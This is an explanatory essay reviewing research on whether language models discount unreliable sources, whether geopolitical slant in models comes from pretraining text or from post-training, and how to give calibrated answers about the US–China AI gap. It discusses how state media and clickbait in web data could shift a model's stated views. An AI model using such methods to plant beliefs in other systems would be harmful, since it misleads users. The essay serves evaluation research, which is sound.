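Suppose researchers ask a model how many counties New York State has, and it says 50. The true answer is 62. The researchers then tell the model that an unreliable site gave the answer as 124, and it raises its answer by 30, to 80. Its error has grown from 12 to 18, so the site's claim has made it less accurate.

Source discernment is the degree to which a model changes its answer more for reliable sources than for unreliable ones. The researchers measure it with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank all the trials by the site's reliability and again by how far the answer moved, then compare the rankings. If there are no ties, the formula is

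ρ = 1 − 6 Σ *d*ᵢ² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of trials and *d*ᵢ is the difference between trial *i*'s two ranks. A score of 1 means that the model always moves more for more reliable sites, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse. Here is the New York trial with three more invented ones:

| Site's reliability | Change in answer | Rank by reliability | Rank by change | *d*² |
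|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.4 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 15 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. This model would give slightly too much weight to unreliable sites.

### Near-chance results

Ashkinaze and colleagues tested 13 models across about 670,000 trials, and none did much better than chance at discounting unreliable sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had the highest source discernment scores, at 0.06. GPT-5 scored 0.032, and Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest score, at 0.019. The models fall well short of what users wanted in a related survey, where 96% of 144 American chatbot users agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for more reliable sources.

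The correlations may understate how much a source's reliability affects the models, because the researchers pooled questions with answers of very different sizes. A slight change to a figure in the millions counts as a bigger movement than a drastic change to a number of counties, whatever the source. But a second measure avoids this problem by comparing trials with the same question and the same distortion of the true answer. On this measure, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time. Counting ties as half pulls the figure towards 50%, but the result is still poor.

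Popularity mattered about twice as much as reliability, with an average correlation of 0.07 compared with 0.03. The researchers suspect that models learn to treat popularity as a sign of trustworthiness. Both correlations are too small to predict much about what a model will do in a particular case. Even a strong preference for popular sites would not protect against a well-known site with a poor record, though it would offer some protection from little-read networks such as Pravda.

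Newer and larger models were generally better at changing their answers when a claim was closer to the truth than their first answer. GPT-5 also kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Source discernment did not consistently improve with newer or larger models. GPT-4o scored higher than the smaller GPT-4o mini, but GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-5 mini and lower than GPT-4o. A model can reject an implausible number by reasoning about it, but judging a site requires knowing its record. The newest models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

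Two models got no better at source discernment when the researchers told them either that a site's answer had been verified through a web search or that it had been found in a search result. The researchers tried these wordings because a user in the main test simply reports what a site said, and a sensible model might ignore hearsay. A site's overall rating may also matter less for trivia, since a site that distorts political news may still count New York's counties correctly. That could justify a smaller discount, but hardly one so close to zero.

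### Judging a source and using the judgment

A model could fail this test because it can't distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones, or because it can but doesn't use that ability when answering. To separate the two explanations, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before answering again. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the independent ratings, so the models could identify reliable sites moderately well.

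With this prompt, source discernment was 0.089 when the researchers used the independent ratings and 0.46 when they used the models' own. Models therefore acted on their own ratings to some extent, but not consistently. The 0.46 may overstate how much they did so, because they saw the site's answer before they rated the site. A model that found a number absurd could have rated the site low for that reason and then ignored the number.

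Asking for a rating still improved source discernment, and it costs very little. Other instructions helped in different ways:

- Asking a model to decide first whether its original answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers.
- Asking it to reason step by step improved two measures of how well it distinguished helpful claims from harmful ones.
- Telling it to combine its earlier belief with the new evidence according to the source's reliability improved source discernment, but also made it change its answers too much and abandon more correct ones.

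The researchers recommend that developers of search-based systems add instructions like these. That seems worthwhile, but 0.089 is still a very low score, so asking for a reliability rating won't do much on its own to protect answers from bad search results.

Models also made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well. Across 65 combinations of model and dataset, a model's initial accuracy had a correlation of 0.58 with the share of its changes that were improvements. This is a problem for obscure claims about AI, where a model knows little that it could check a site against and, in a data void, has few other pages to consult.

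### Sources described as unreliable

If a prompt states how reliable a source is, a model's failure to discount it can't be due to a lack of knowledge about the source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was correct. They measured how much the hint changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of the model choosing that answer.

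A professor's hint had the most influence, but hints from a friend or a dog had nearly as much. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's hint raised the log-odds of the hinted answer by at least 2 on average. That multiplies the odds by more than 7, enough to raise an answer's probability from 10% to about 45%.

The researchers then stated how often the source was right. For a question with four options, an ideal reasoner who believed the description would change the log-odds by

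log(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

where *r* is the source's accuracy. The change is zero at 25%, because a source that is right that often is only guessing, and it is negative below that. The models moved towards the suggested answer even when the source was right 25% of the time, and even when it was never right. As the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift should have grown by 5.89. It grew by 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

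Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds by about 0.44 on average. This multiplies the odds by roughly 1.55, about as much as an honest but weak report does in the ten-report example. When the researchers put ordinary hints in a mock web page, a warning not to trust the page reduced the hints' influence but didn't eliminate it. The models could also lower the odds, as they did when a professor said that an answer was wrong.

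Guo and colleagues suggest that training which rewards models for following hints could produce this behavior. A small artificial model rewarded equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one learned to follow both, though it followed the informative one more. They haven't shown that this happened in Qwen or Gemma. All three models they tested had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and much larger models may give more weight to a source's stated accuracy.

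### Choosing between two sources

Comparing sources seems easier for models than judging one alone. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models documents written in the style of particular sources, from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan, fan fiction and unattributed conspiratorial rants. Each document carried its supposed web address. The documents described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so the models couldn't rely on information from their training. The researchers told the models to ignore untrustworthy documents.

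The test has three tasks. In the first, only an untrustworthy document contains the answer, and the model should say it doesn't know. In the second, a trustworthy document gives one number and an untrustworthy one gives another. In the third, the model writes a factual summary and should leave out anything that appears only in the untrustworthy document. The table shows the percentage of errors when the untrustworthy document was an unattributed rant and the trustworthy one imitated *Britannica*.

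| Model | Only the rant has the answer | The two contradict each other | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2 | 32.5 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 11.2 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 99.7 | 2.7 | 26.8 |
| o3 | 100.0 | 1.8 | 42.2 |

Models did much better on the second task than on the first, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3, which reason before they answer. OpenAI's o3 almost always preferred the encyclopedia to the rant, but when it had only the rant, it repeated the rant's answer every time. Recognizing a bad source therefore protects models far more when they also have a better one.

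The models could identify the better sources when asked, as in Learn2Discern, but often didn't use that judgment in their answers. In one case, Gemini noted in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction. In another, it recognized that a Reuters article was more trustworthy than one from an unknown source, yet replied that it didn't know which was right.

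Models can probably tell an encyclopedia from a rant by style alone, but clickbait often looks like news. Ahdritz and Kleiman also tested 413 pairs of news articles, with one article in each pair from Reuters and the other from an unreliable site covering the same story. They inserted a harmless detail, such as the color of someone's shirt, and made the two articles disagree about it. GPT-4o was wrong 28.8% of the time, compared with an average of 20.3% on the invented documents, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong 24.0% of the time, compared with 9.3%. A content farm that copies a newspaper's layout and tone would probably be harder to discount than one that rants.

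Some of these errors are debatable. On the second task, the researchers marked answers wrong for giving both numbers, but giving both can be reasonable when sources conflict. The models sometimes suspected that the information was invented, which may have affected their answers. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

Differences in design can explain why the two tests' results seem to conflict. Ahdritz and Kleiman told models to discard bad sources and usually gave them a clear contrast between good and bad ones. In their main test, Ashkinaze and colleagues gave no such instruction and showed models one news site at a time. Models seem able to discount a bad source when they have both a reason to think about reliability and a better source to compare it with, but they rarely do so unprompted.

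### What the tests leave out

Neither test gave a model several copies of the same story, so we don't know whether a model would treat ten copies as ten separate reports. Researchers could check this by giving a model one report, ten copies of it, or ten reports based on separate evidence. The ten copies should have little more effect than the single report.

All the questions in Learn2Discern had numeric answers, and none concerned AI strategy. The same design could test how models answer a question about how many advanced chips China produces, but not whether AI development is a race. Models may also weigh sources differently on political subjects, where post-training often encourages caution.

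Forecasts would be fairly easy to add, because the formula for source discernment uses only the source's reliability and the change in the answer, so researchers don't need to know the correct answer. They could ask a model for the probability that China will lead in AI in 2028, tell it that a content farm or a respected research group puts the probability at 90%, and compare how far its answer moves in each case.

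## Does geopolitical slant come from the data or from post-training?

Even if a model picks up a slant from unreliable web pages, post-training could remove or replace it before anyone uses the model. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, tested researchers' common assumption that geopolitical slant comes from web text and concluded that it originates in post-training. Salnikov and colleagues, for example, make that assumption when they trace the slant to the dominant narratives in training data. If Bladon and Bent are right, removing AI-race clickbait from training data would do little to change how models talk about rival states.

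Bladon and Bent compared the base and chat versions of seven open models, each from a different developer. The test used 79 short stories about disputes between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a foreign military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other calls the intrusion deliberate. They filled in the names of eight countries, which make 28 pairs, and asked the models in English, French and Chinese whether country A or country B had acted more justifiably.

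### How the forced choice works

A model might choose A because it tends to pick the letter A, or because it always blames the intruder. To cancel out any bias toward a letter, the researchers presented each pair of countries in both orders and averaged the results. To account for blaming the intruder, they wrote versions of each type of dispute in which the first-named country was the aggressor and others in which it was the defender. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. A model that favors China should choose China for the original question and the other country for this one.

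Many stories failed this last check. The main results use the 31 stories for which models gave opposite answers to the two questions in at least 70% of model-language combinations. A looser filter that kept 75 stories gave effects in the same direction.

Instead of counting answers, Bladon and Bent used the probabilities that a model assigned to A and B as its next token:

favor toward China = log P(China) − log P(other country)

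This is a log-odds score, where zero means no preference. A score of 2.91 means odds of *e*^2.91, or about 18 to 1, so the model would choose China about 95% of the time. A score of −0.15 means it would choose China about 46% of the time.

The scores for English prompts were:

| Model | Developer's country | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | France | −0.73 | −2.77 | −2.04 |
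| Llama 3 8B | United States | about −0.2 | −0.96 | about −0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | about −0.25 | −1.01 | about −0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |

Bladon and Bent describe six of the seven base models, all but GLM, as near neutral. This understates Mistral's slant, since its score means odds of about 2 to 1 against China. Mistral's base model also put only 0.04% of its probability on A or B, so its score is weak evidence of what it would normally write.

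All three Western models moved against China during post-training, and three of the four Chinese ones moved towards it. Only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China. Its odds of doing so rose about 21-fold, which is the best evidence in the study that post-training can change a model's response to a country's name. Qwen still favored China under three other wordings of the question, and an instruction to be as neutral as possible removed only about half of the preference.

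### Seven small models

The evidence that models move toward their developer's side is weaker. If each model had moved in a random direction, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time, so this sign test isn't significant. Bladon and Bent also ran a t-test, which accounts for the size of each move. The average move toward the developer's side was 1.16 (p = 0.032). Both results can be right, because the t-test uses more information. But the t-test also makes assumptions about how the moves are distributed, and seven values are too few to check them.

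Without Qwen, the average move falls to 0.84. The variation between models falls too, so a t-test on the other six still gives a p-value of about 0.047. Significance depends more on GLM, since the p-value is about 0.07 without GLM and about 0.12 without both GLM and Qwen. Bladon and Bent suspect that GLM's base model had already learned from instruction-style examples, so they leave it out of the claim that base models are neutral, but they still count its move toward China.

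The definition of the developer's side also matters. For Western models, the researchers counted any move against China as favoring the developer's side. But those models disfavored China most strongly when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when its opponent was the United States. A tendency to favor less powerful countries could produce this pattern without any bias toward the West. Mistral, the French model, scored −1.46 on favor toward France when asked in English and favored France only when asked in French.

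All seven models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The stories also leave out semiconductor policy and Taiwan, two subjects that matter a lot in writing about an AI race. The nearest category, disputes over technology exports, produced Qwen's smallest preference for China, at 0.54, or odds of about 1.7 to 1.

### Humans or data?

The experiment compares models before and after post-training, which doesn't separate human influence from the influence of data. Post-training also uses data, including example answers and pairs of answers ranked by preference, and other models may have written or ranked some of it. Developers don't disclose enough to show which part of post-training changed the scores. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the change could be a side effect of training models to be helpful or harmless, rather than the result of a decision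 about countries.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) shows how text could have this effect during post-training. A sample of Olmo 3's main pretraining data contained 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. In the example answers used for post-training, the ratio was 6.3 to 1. A developer could therefore shift a model's politics by choosing which examples to train on, even if nobody rated an answer about politics.

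Bladon and Bent also admit that their base models may have leanings that the forced-choice test doesn't reveal. They can't tell in general whether post-training creates a preference or makes an existing one show up on the test.

Base models can produce slanted text. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The base model wrote that Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people" and that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". Many such completions might average to a score near zero, even though few of them are neutral. The chat version gave balanced overviews of the political topics. Post-training made this model's political writing less slanted, but it made most of Bladon and Bent's models more slanted on their test.

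Bladon and Bent's figures also contain a sign of slant before post-training. All seven base models were more favorable to China in Chinese than in English, by 0.06 to 0.81. If language made no difference, all seven would shift in the same direction only about 1.6% of the time. The difference most likely comes from pretraining text. The difference is small compared with Qwen's change of 3.06, and the translations may have exaggerated it, since Claude wrote the Chinese versions in the style of Xinhua news reports.

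### Evidence for the data

In the *Nature* experiments by Waight and colleagues, the effect of scripted Chinese news persisted after post-training. This doesn't contradict Bladon and Bent's results, because Bladon and Bent measured what post-training changed while holding each model's pretraining fixed, whereas Waight and colleagues varied the text and held post-training fixed. Neither study shows whether the data or post-training matters more. Waight and colleagues also used only general English instructions for post-training, probably much less than a company would use.

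To compare the effects of pretraining and post-training, researchers have to vary both. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did so while testing for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example answers, and repeated every combination three times. Pretraining mattered more, as models that shared a base had more similar biases than models that shared examples. But neither grouping was very distinct. On a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly models fall into groups, grouping by base scored 0.10 and grouping by examples scored 0.03.

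OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so their training data may not explain all of the resemblance. The experiment also left out training on ranked answers, which can create preferences that training on example answers doesn't. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) followed a preference for harmless options through the training of Olmo 3.1 32B. The preference barely changed until the developers trained the model on ranked pairs of chat answers, and then it jumped. There was no such jump in a related model trained on ranked pairs for reasoning tasks, so the content of the ranked answers seems to matter, not just the use of ranking.

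Ceron and colleagues report what looks like stronger evidence that slant comes from the data, but the similarity between datasets weakens part of it. Across eight policy issues, the positions in a model's training text had an average correlation of 0.88 with the positions the model took. Olmo 3's base model also already leaned in the same directions as its later versions. The pretraining datasets, however, had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model would probably match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as its own.

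### Post-training may select among views

One explanation that fits most of these results is that pretraining teaches a model many points of view, and post-training makes one of them the default. A model might learn in pretraining to write like a state newspaper, a content farm and a cautious analyst, then learn in post-training to normally write like the analyst.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a version of this idea called the Persona Selection Model, in which post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a model learned to imitate. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports part of this account by showing that patterns of internal activity linked to character traits appear early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the model after post-training. Tam likewise found that post-training left a partisan pattern inside Llama but mostly disconnected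 it from what the model wrote.

Bladon and Bent's test with invented countries is also consistent with this. Qwen's chat version most favored "Zhaodong", a Chinese-sounding name, and least favored the English-sounding "Bretherland". Post-training is unlikely to have covered either country, so it more likely strengthened or exposed associations with Chinese and English names that the model had learned earlier.

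Selecting a ready-made character from pretraining probably isn't the whole process. In *Story Imprinting*, researchers trained models on stories about human characters, and the assistant picked up arbitrary habits, such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger. These habits are hard to see as part of a character that already existed.

If post-training mainly selects from what a model learned in pretraining, clickbait should matter most when it supplies something that other text doesn't. Removing it from the training data would hardly affect the framing of AI development as a race, which models can also learn from officials and journalists. But it could keep models from learning a claim that reputable outlets rarely repeat, such as the one about a Chinese one-nanometer chip. Two developers could also start with the same pretraining data and, through different post-training, produce one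 model that constantly describes AI development as a race and another that rarely does.

### Forced choices and written answers

The disagreement may also come partly from how researchers question the models. Waight and colleagues judged written answers, while Bladon and Bent's main test allowed only A or B. Tam argues that a forced choice can make a model look biased by preventing it from giving the balanced answer it would normally write.

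Bladon and Bent checked this by asking each chat model to explain its reasoning in one or two sentences before choosing. They collected 60 replies per model and scored each as 1 if it chose China and −1 if it didn't. Qwen averaged 0.03, so it chose China about half the time. It tended to pick whichever country was labeled B and then justify that choice. Its probabilities at the moment of choosing still favored China by about 2.3 to 1, but a reader of the replies would have seen little sign of the 18-to-1 preference in the main test. Mistral and Gemma slanted visibly against China, choosing it in only about 25% and 29% of their replies.

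Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, give another reason to separate a model's settled preferences from its reactions to a prompt. They asked Olmo 3 7B to choose a random item on 4,442 topics, such as butterflies, and then put the same choice into 30 everyday situations, such as decorating a birthday invitation. They repeated this at each stage of training:

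| Stage | Topics with a favorite that survived rewording | Topics with a favorite that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After example answers | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all post-training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

Most of the favorites that stayed the same after rewording were present before post-training, which mainly added favorites that changed with the wording. If the same is true of strategic claims, clickbait in pretraining could influence a model's stated beliefs more than Bladon and Bent's conclusion suggests. But a favorite butterfly is very different from a view about China, and Qwen's preference stayed the same after rewording even though it appeared only after post-training.

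Vo and colleagues also conclude that consistent favorites are harder to remove than others. Their results support this for changes to the prompt, which removed about 15% of consistent favorites and 23% of the others, but not for further training on varied answers, which removed a little over 40% of both. So a developer could probably weaken a slant from pretraining without repeating the pretraining.

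The format of the question could determine whether researchers find an effect from AI-race clickbait. Clickbait might add words like "lead", "sprint" and "winner" to a model's descriptions of AI policy without changing its answer to "Is China ahead of the United States in AI?" Researchers who asked only yes-or-no questions would miss this change in style, and those who only counted race vocabulary could mistake it for a change in the model's answer about who is ahead.

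### The language of the question

Waight and colleagues found the largest effects in Chinese, whereas Bladon and Bent's main results are in English. Post-training in one language may only partly change answers in another, which would explain why the effect of state media shrank when Waight and colleagues translated the post-training examples from English into Chinese.

Switching from English to Chinese moved five of Bladon and Bent's seven chat models toward China, but the chat models' average shift wasn't statistically distinguishable from that of the base models (p = 0.66). This suggests that pretraining may account for much of the gap between languages, while post-training changes how favorable a model is overall.

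Some results don't fit this division. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, DeepSeek's answers about Taiwan were worse in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what we would expect if Chinese web text were the main cause. Deliberate tuning for foreign audiences could explain this, but the study couldn't rule out other explanations. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 gave more favorable answers about China than GPT-4o on 99% of prompts, in both languages. A developer's choices can evidently affect answers in more than one language, but those choices include pretraining data as well as post-training.

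If language explains much of the disagreement, English clickbait should have little effect on English answers, because the model's training data contains so much other English text and most of its post-training was in English. The same articles could have a larger effect if they were translated into a language with few web pages and the model was asked questions in that language. Li and colleagues found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, so a determined publisher can supply a large share of a model's training data in such a language.

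### An experiment to separate the explanations

A simple first step would be to ask questions about AI competition at every stage of training a model such as Olmo 3, whose developers have released the intermediate versions. Bladon and Bent call this comparison the obvious next step for their own work. It would show when a slant appears, but not which text caused it. The questions would also have to suit base models. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) offers one method, which is to give a model a real Swiss politician's answers to 60 questions and ask it to predict the next answer. Post-training barely changed the average error in Llama 3.1 70B's predicted level of agreement, but it reversed the error on one question. The model overestimated by 21 percentage points how many politicians thought a parent should stay home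 with a child before post-training, and underestimated it by 26.5 points afterwards.

A fuller experiment would train copies of one base model with and without AI-race clickbait, mixed into ordinary text rather than added at the end. Researchers would then give each copy one of two kinds of post-training. One would reward cautious answers about AI competition, and the other would reward confident answers that take sides. For a claim that appears only in clickbait, the important quantity would be

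interaction = (*C*₂ − *N*₂) − (*C*₁ − *N*₁)

where *C* and *N* are the shares of answers that repeat the claim with and without clickbait in training, and 1 and 2 stand for cautious and confident post-training.

Suppose clickbait raises the share from 2% to 4% after cautious post-training and from 5% to 35% after confident post-training. The interaction is the difference between those increases, 30 minus 2, or 28 percentage points. We would expect an interaction like this if post-training selects among views that the data supplied. If the two influences only add, the interaction should be close to zero. Testing the same models with both forced choices and written answers would show how much the result depends on format. To test the effect of language, researchers would repeat the training with the clickbait translated into a language with little web text, and also vary the language of the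 post-training.

The basic design needs four models, or twelve with three runs of each. The repeats matter because Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases changed substantially between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

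## Making answers on contested strategic claims better calibrated

Someone who asks a chatbot "How far is China behind the United States in AI?" could mean its models, its chips or its prospects for 2028. Published estimates of the gap in models range from about three to eight months, while estimates for computing power aren't given in months. A well-calibrated answer has to make clear which gap it describes. Developers also need different tests for the facts, forecasts and value judgments that the question combines.

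### How far behind is China?

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. He took an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

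Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Its score didn't fall over the next 29 days, but the measure grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Comparing the November 4 figure with the one from 29 days later would therefore give the false impression that China was slipping.

Raschka's figure compares downloadable models with closed ones, which isn't quite the same as comparing China with the United States, because a Chinese company could have a stronger closed model. The best American downloadable model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China led by about three months among downloadable models. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

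The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for the research group Epoch AI and found that the best open-weight one was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some scores come from only a few tests.

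The US government's estimate is larger still, though it concerns an older model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. CAISI is the government's center for testing AI, housed within NIST, the federal standards agency.

Other people put the American lead higher or lower, or doubt that public tests can measure it. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might have very good models it hasn't released. That is possible, but American companies have unreleased models too, so it doesn't show whether public estimates of the lead are too high or too low.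 Another executive argued that China lacks the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. This is a reason to doubt that China will catch up, but it doesn't measure how good China's current models are.

Estimates of computing power show a much larger gap. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied satellite images of one of China's largest AI data centers. They used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and from that how many chips they held. They estimated that the operating chips were equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a range of about 3% to 12% if Colossus 2's capacity is treated as exact.

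Comparing two data centers doesn't show how two countries compare. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, so China has received about 14% as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare chipmakers and expect Huawei to produce roughly 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia. China also has Nvidia chips, so the gap between the two companies is wider than the gap between the countries. The figures of 4%, 7% and 14% can all be right because they compare different things.

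### Why the estimates in months differ

How far behind a model appears can depend on the test. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% overall on tests of hacking ability, compared with an average of 76.2% for top American models. Shen was reporting on a joint British and American study, which the US government's NIST published as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). A headline could call the same model "three months behind" or "less than half as good". Both could be accurate even for the same skill, because a model with half the leader's score can be only months behind if scores are rising fast.

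How far behind open models appear also depends on whether developers can see the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on private ones but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a public test, or that the test questions end up in the training data. If so, estimates of the gap based on public tests are too low.

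Some estimates of the gap describe a single day, while others cover a period. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind on its general index since January 2026. Unlike Raschka's figure, this average doesn't jump when a company releases a new model.

These differences don't explain everything. Epoch's figures suggest that Chinese models are weaker in cybersecurity than in general ability, but government figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest the opposite. NIST's evaluation put it eight months behind overall, while *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), found it and another Chinese model only four to seven months behind on cybersecurity. The institutes used different tests, and nobody has shown which set is better, so a range reflects the evidence more honestly than a single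 number.

The trend is also uncertain. AISI found that the cybersecurity gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 but had since narrowed. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap in general ability was smallest in January 2025, around the release of DeepSeek's R1. Comparisons over long periods are difficult because old tests become too easy to show differences between new models. SemiAnalysis therefore groups tests into eras and scores each model relative to the best result of its era.

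A poor answer to the question might be:

> China is about eight months behind the United States in AI and closing the gap fast, so the race could be over within a year.

The eight months come from a real evaluation, but the answer leaves out the date, the model and the type of test. "Closing the gap fast" treats a disputed trend as settled, and the last clause assumes both that there is a race and that it has an end. A better answer would be:

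> On general tests, China's best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public American ones in early December 2026. On cybersecurity, the gap was six to seven months in October. In April, US government testers estimated that an older Chinese model was eight months behind. China also has far less computing power, having received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, compared with 72% for the United States. These figures leave out unreleased models and don't show who will lead in 2028.

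Some users would prefer one number to this longer answer. A chatbot could give them "three to eight months, depending on the test" and still be accurate.

### Scoring forecasts

Nobody can score the forecast "China will lead in AI in 2028" until someone defines "lead". A usable version would ask whether a Chinese company's model will have the highest score on a named index on December 31, 2028. Researchers can then use the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

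(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80%:

- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event doesn't happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Researchers average the scores over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score rewards forecasters for stating the probability they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is *q*, the expected score for stating *p* is

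*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Suppose China's true chance of leading the index is 30%. A model that states 30% has an expected score of 0.21. A model that has picked up the confidence of clickbait and states 95% has an expected score of 0.63. On this one question, though, the overconfident model would still get the better score 30% of the time, so a single outcome says little about who forecasts well.

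The Forecasting Research Institute tests models on events that haven't happened yet, so they can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025 it reported Brier scores, where lower is better, adjusted for question difficulty. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Based on the trend, the institute projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026. These results are over a year old and probably understate what current models can do.

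Even a model that matched superforecasters overall could be badly wrong about AI, because superforecasters have been badly wrong about it too. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected it to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

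Todd includes his own misses. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was more optimistic than most forecasts, but models reached 94% by September. He also gave AI a 7% chance of solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for this was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, his forecast has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible.

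This record is less decisive than the number of missed forecasts suggests, because most of those forecasts depended on the speed of AI progress. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on nearly all of them. But forecasts of faster change weren't always right. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Training a model to raise every forecast about AI would therefore introduce new errors while correcting this one.

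Todd's findings are also about AI progress in general and don't show which country will benefit. If progress is faster than people expect, a lead of a few months could matter more, because models would improve more in that time, but both countries could speed up together.

### Judging framings and values

Brier scores compare forecasts with outcomes, and no outcome will settle whether "race" is the right word. Wording can also affect how readers interpret a correct figure. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was "only about eight months" behind. Replacing "only" with "still" would suggest a safe lead, yet a fact-checker would have to pass both versions.

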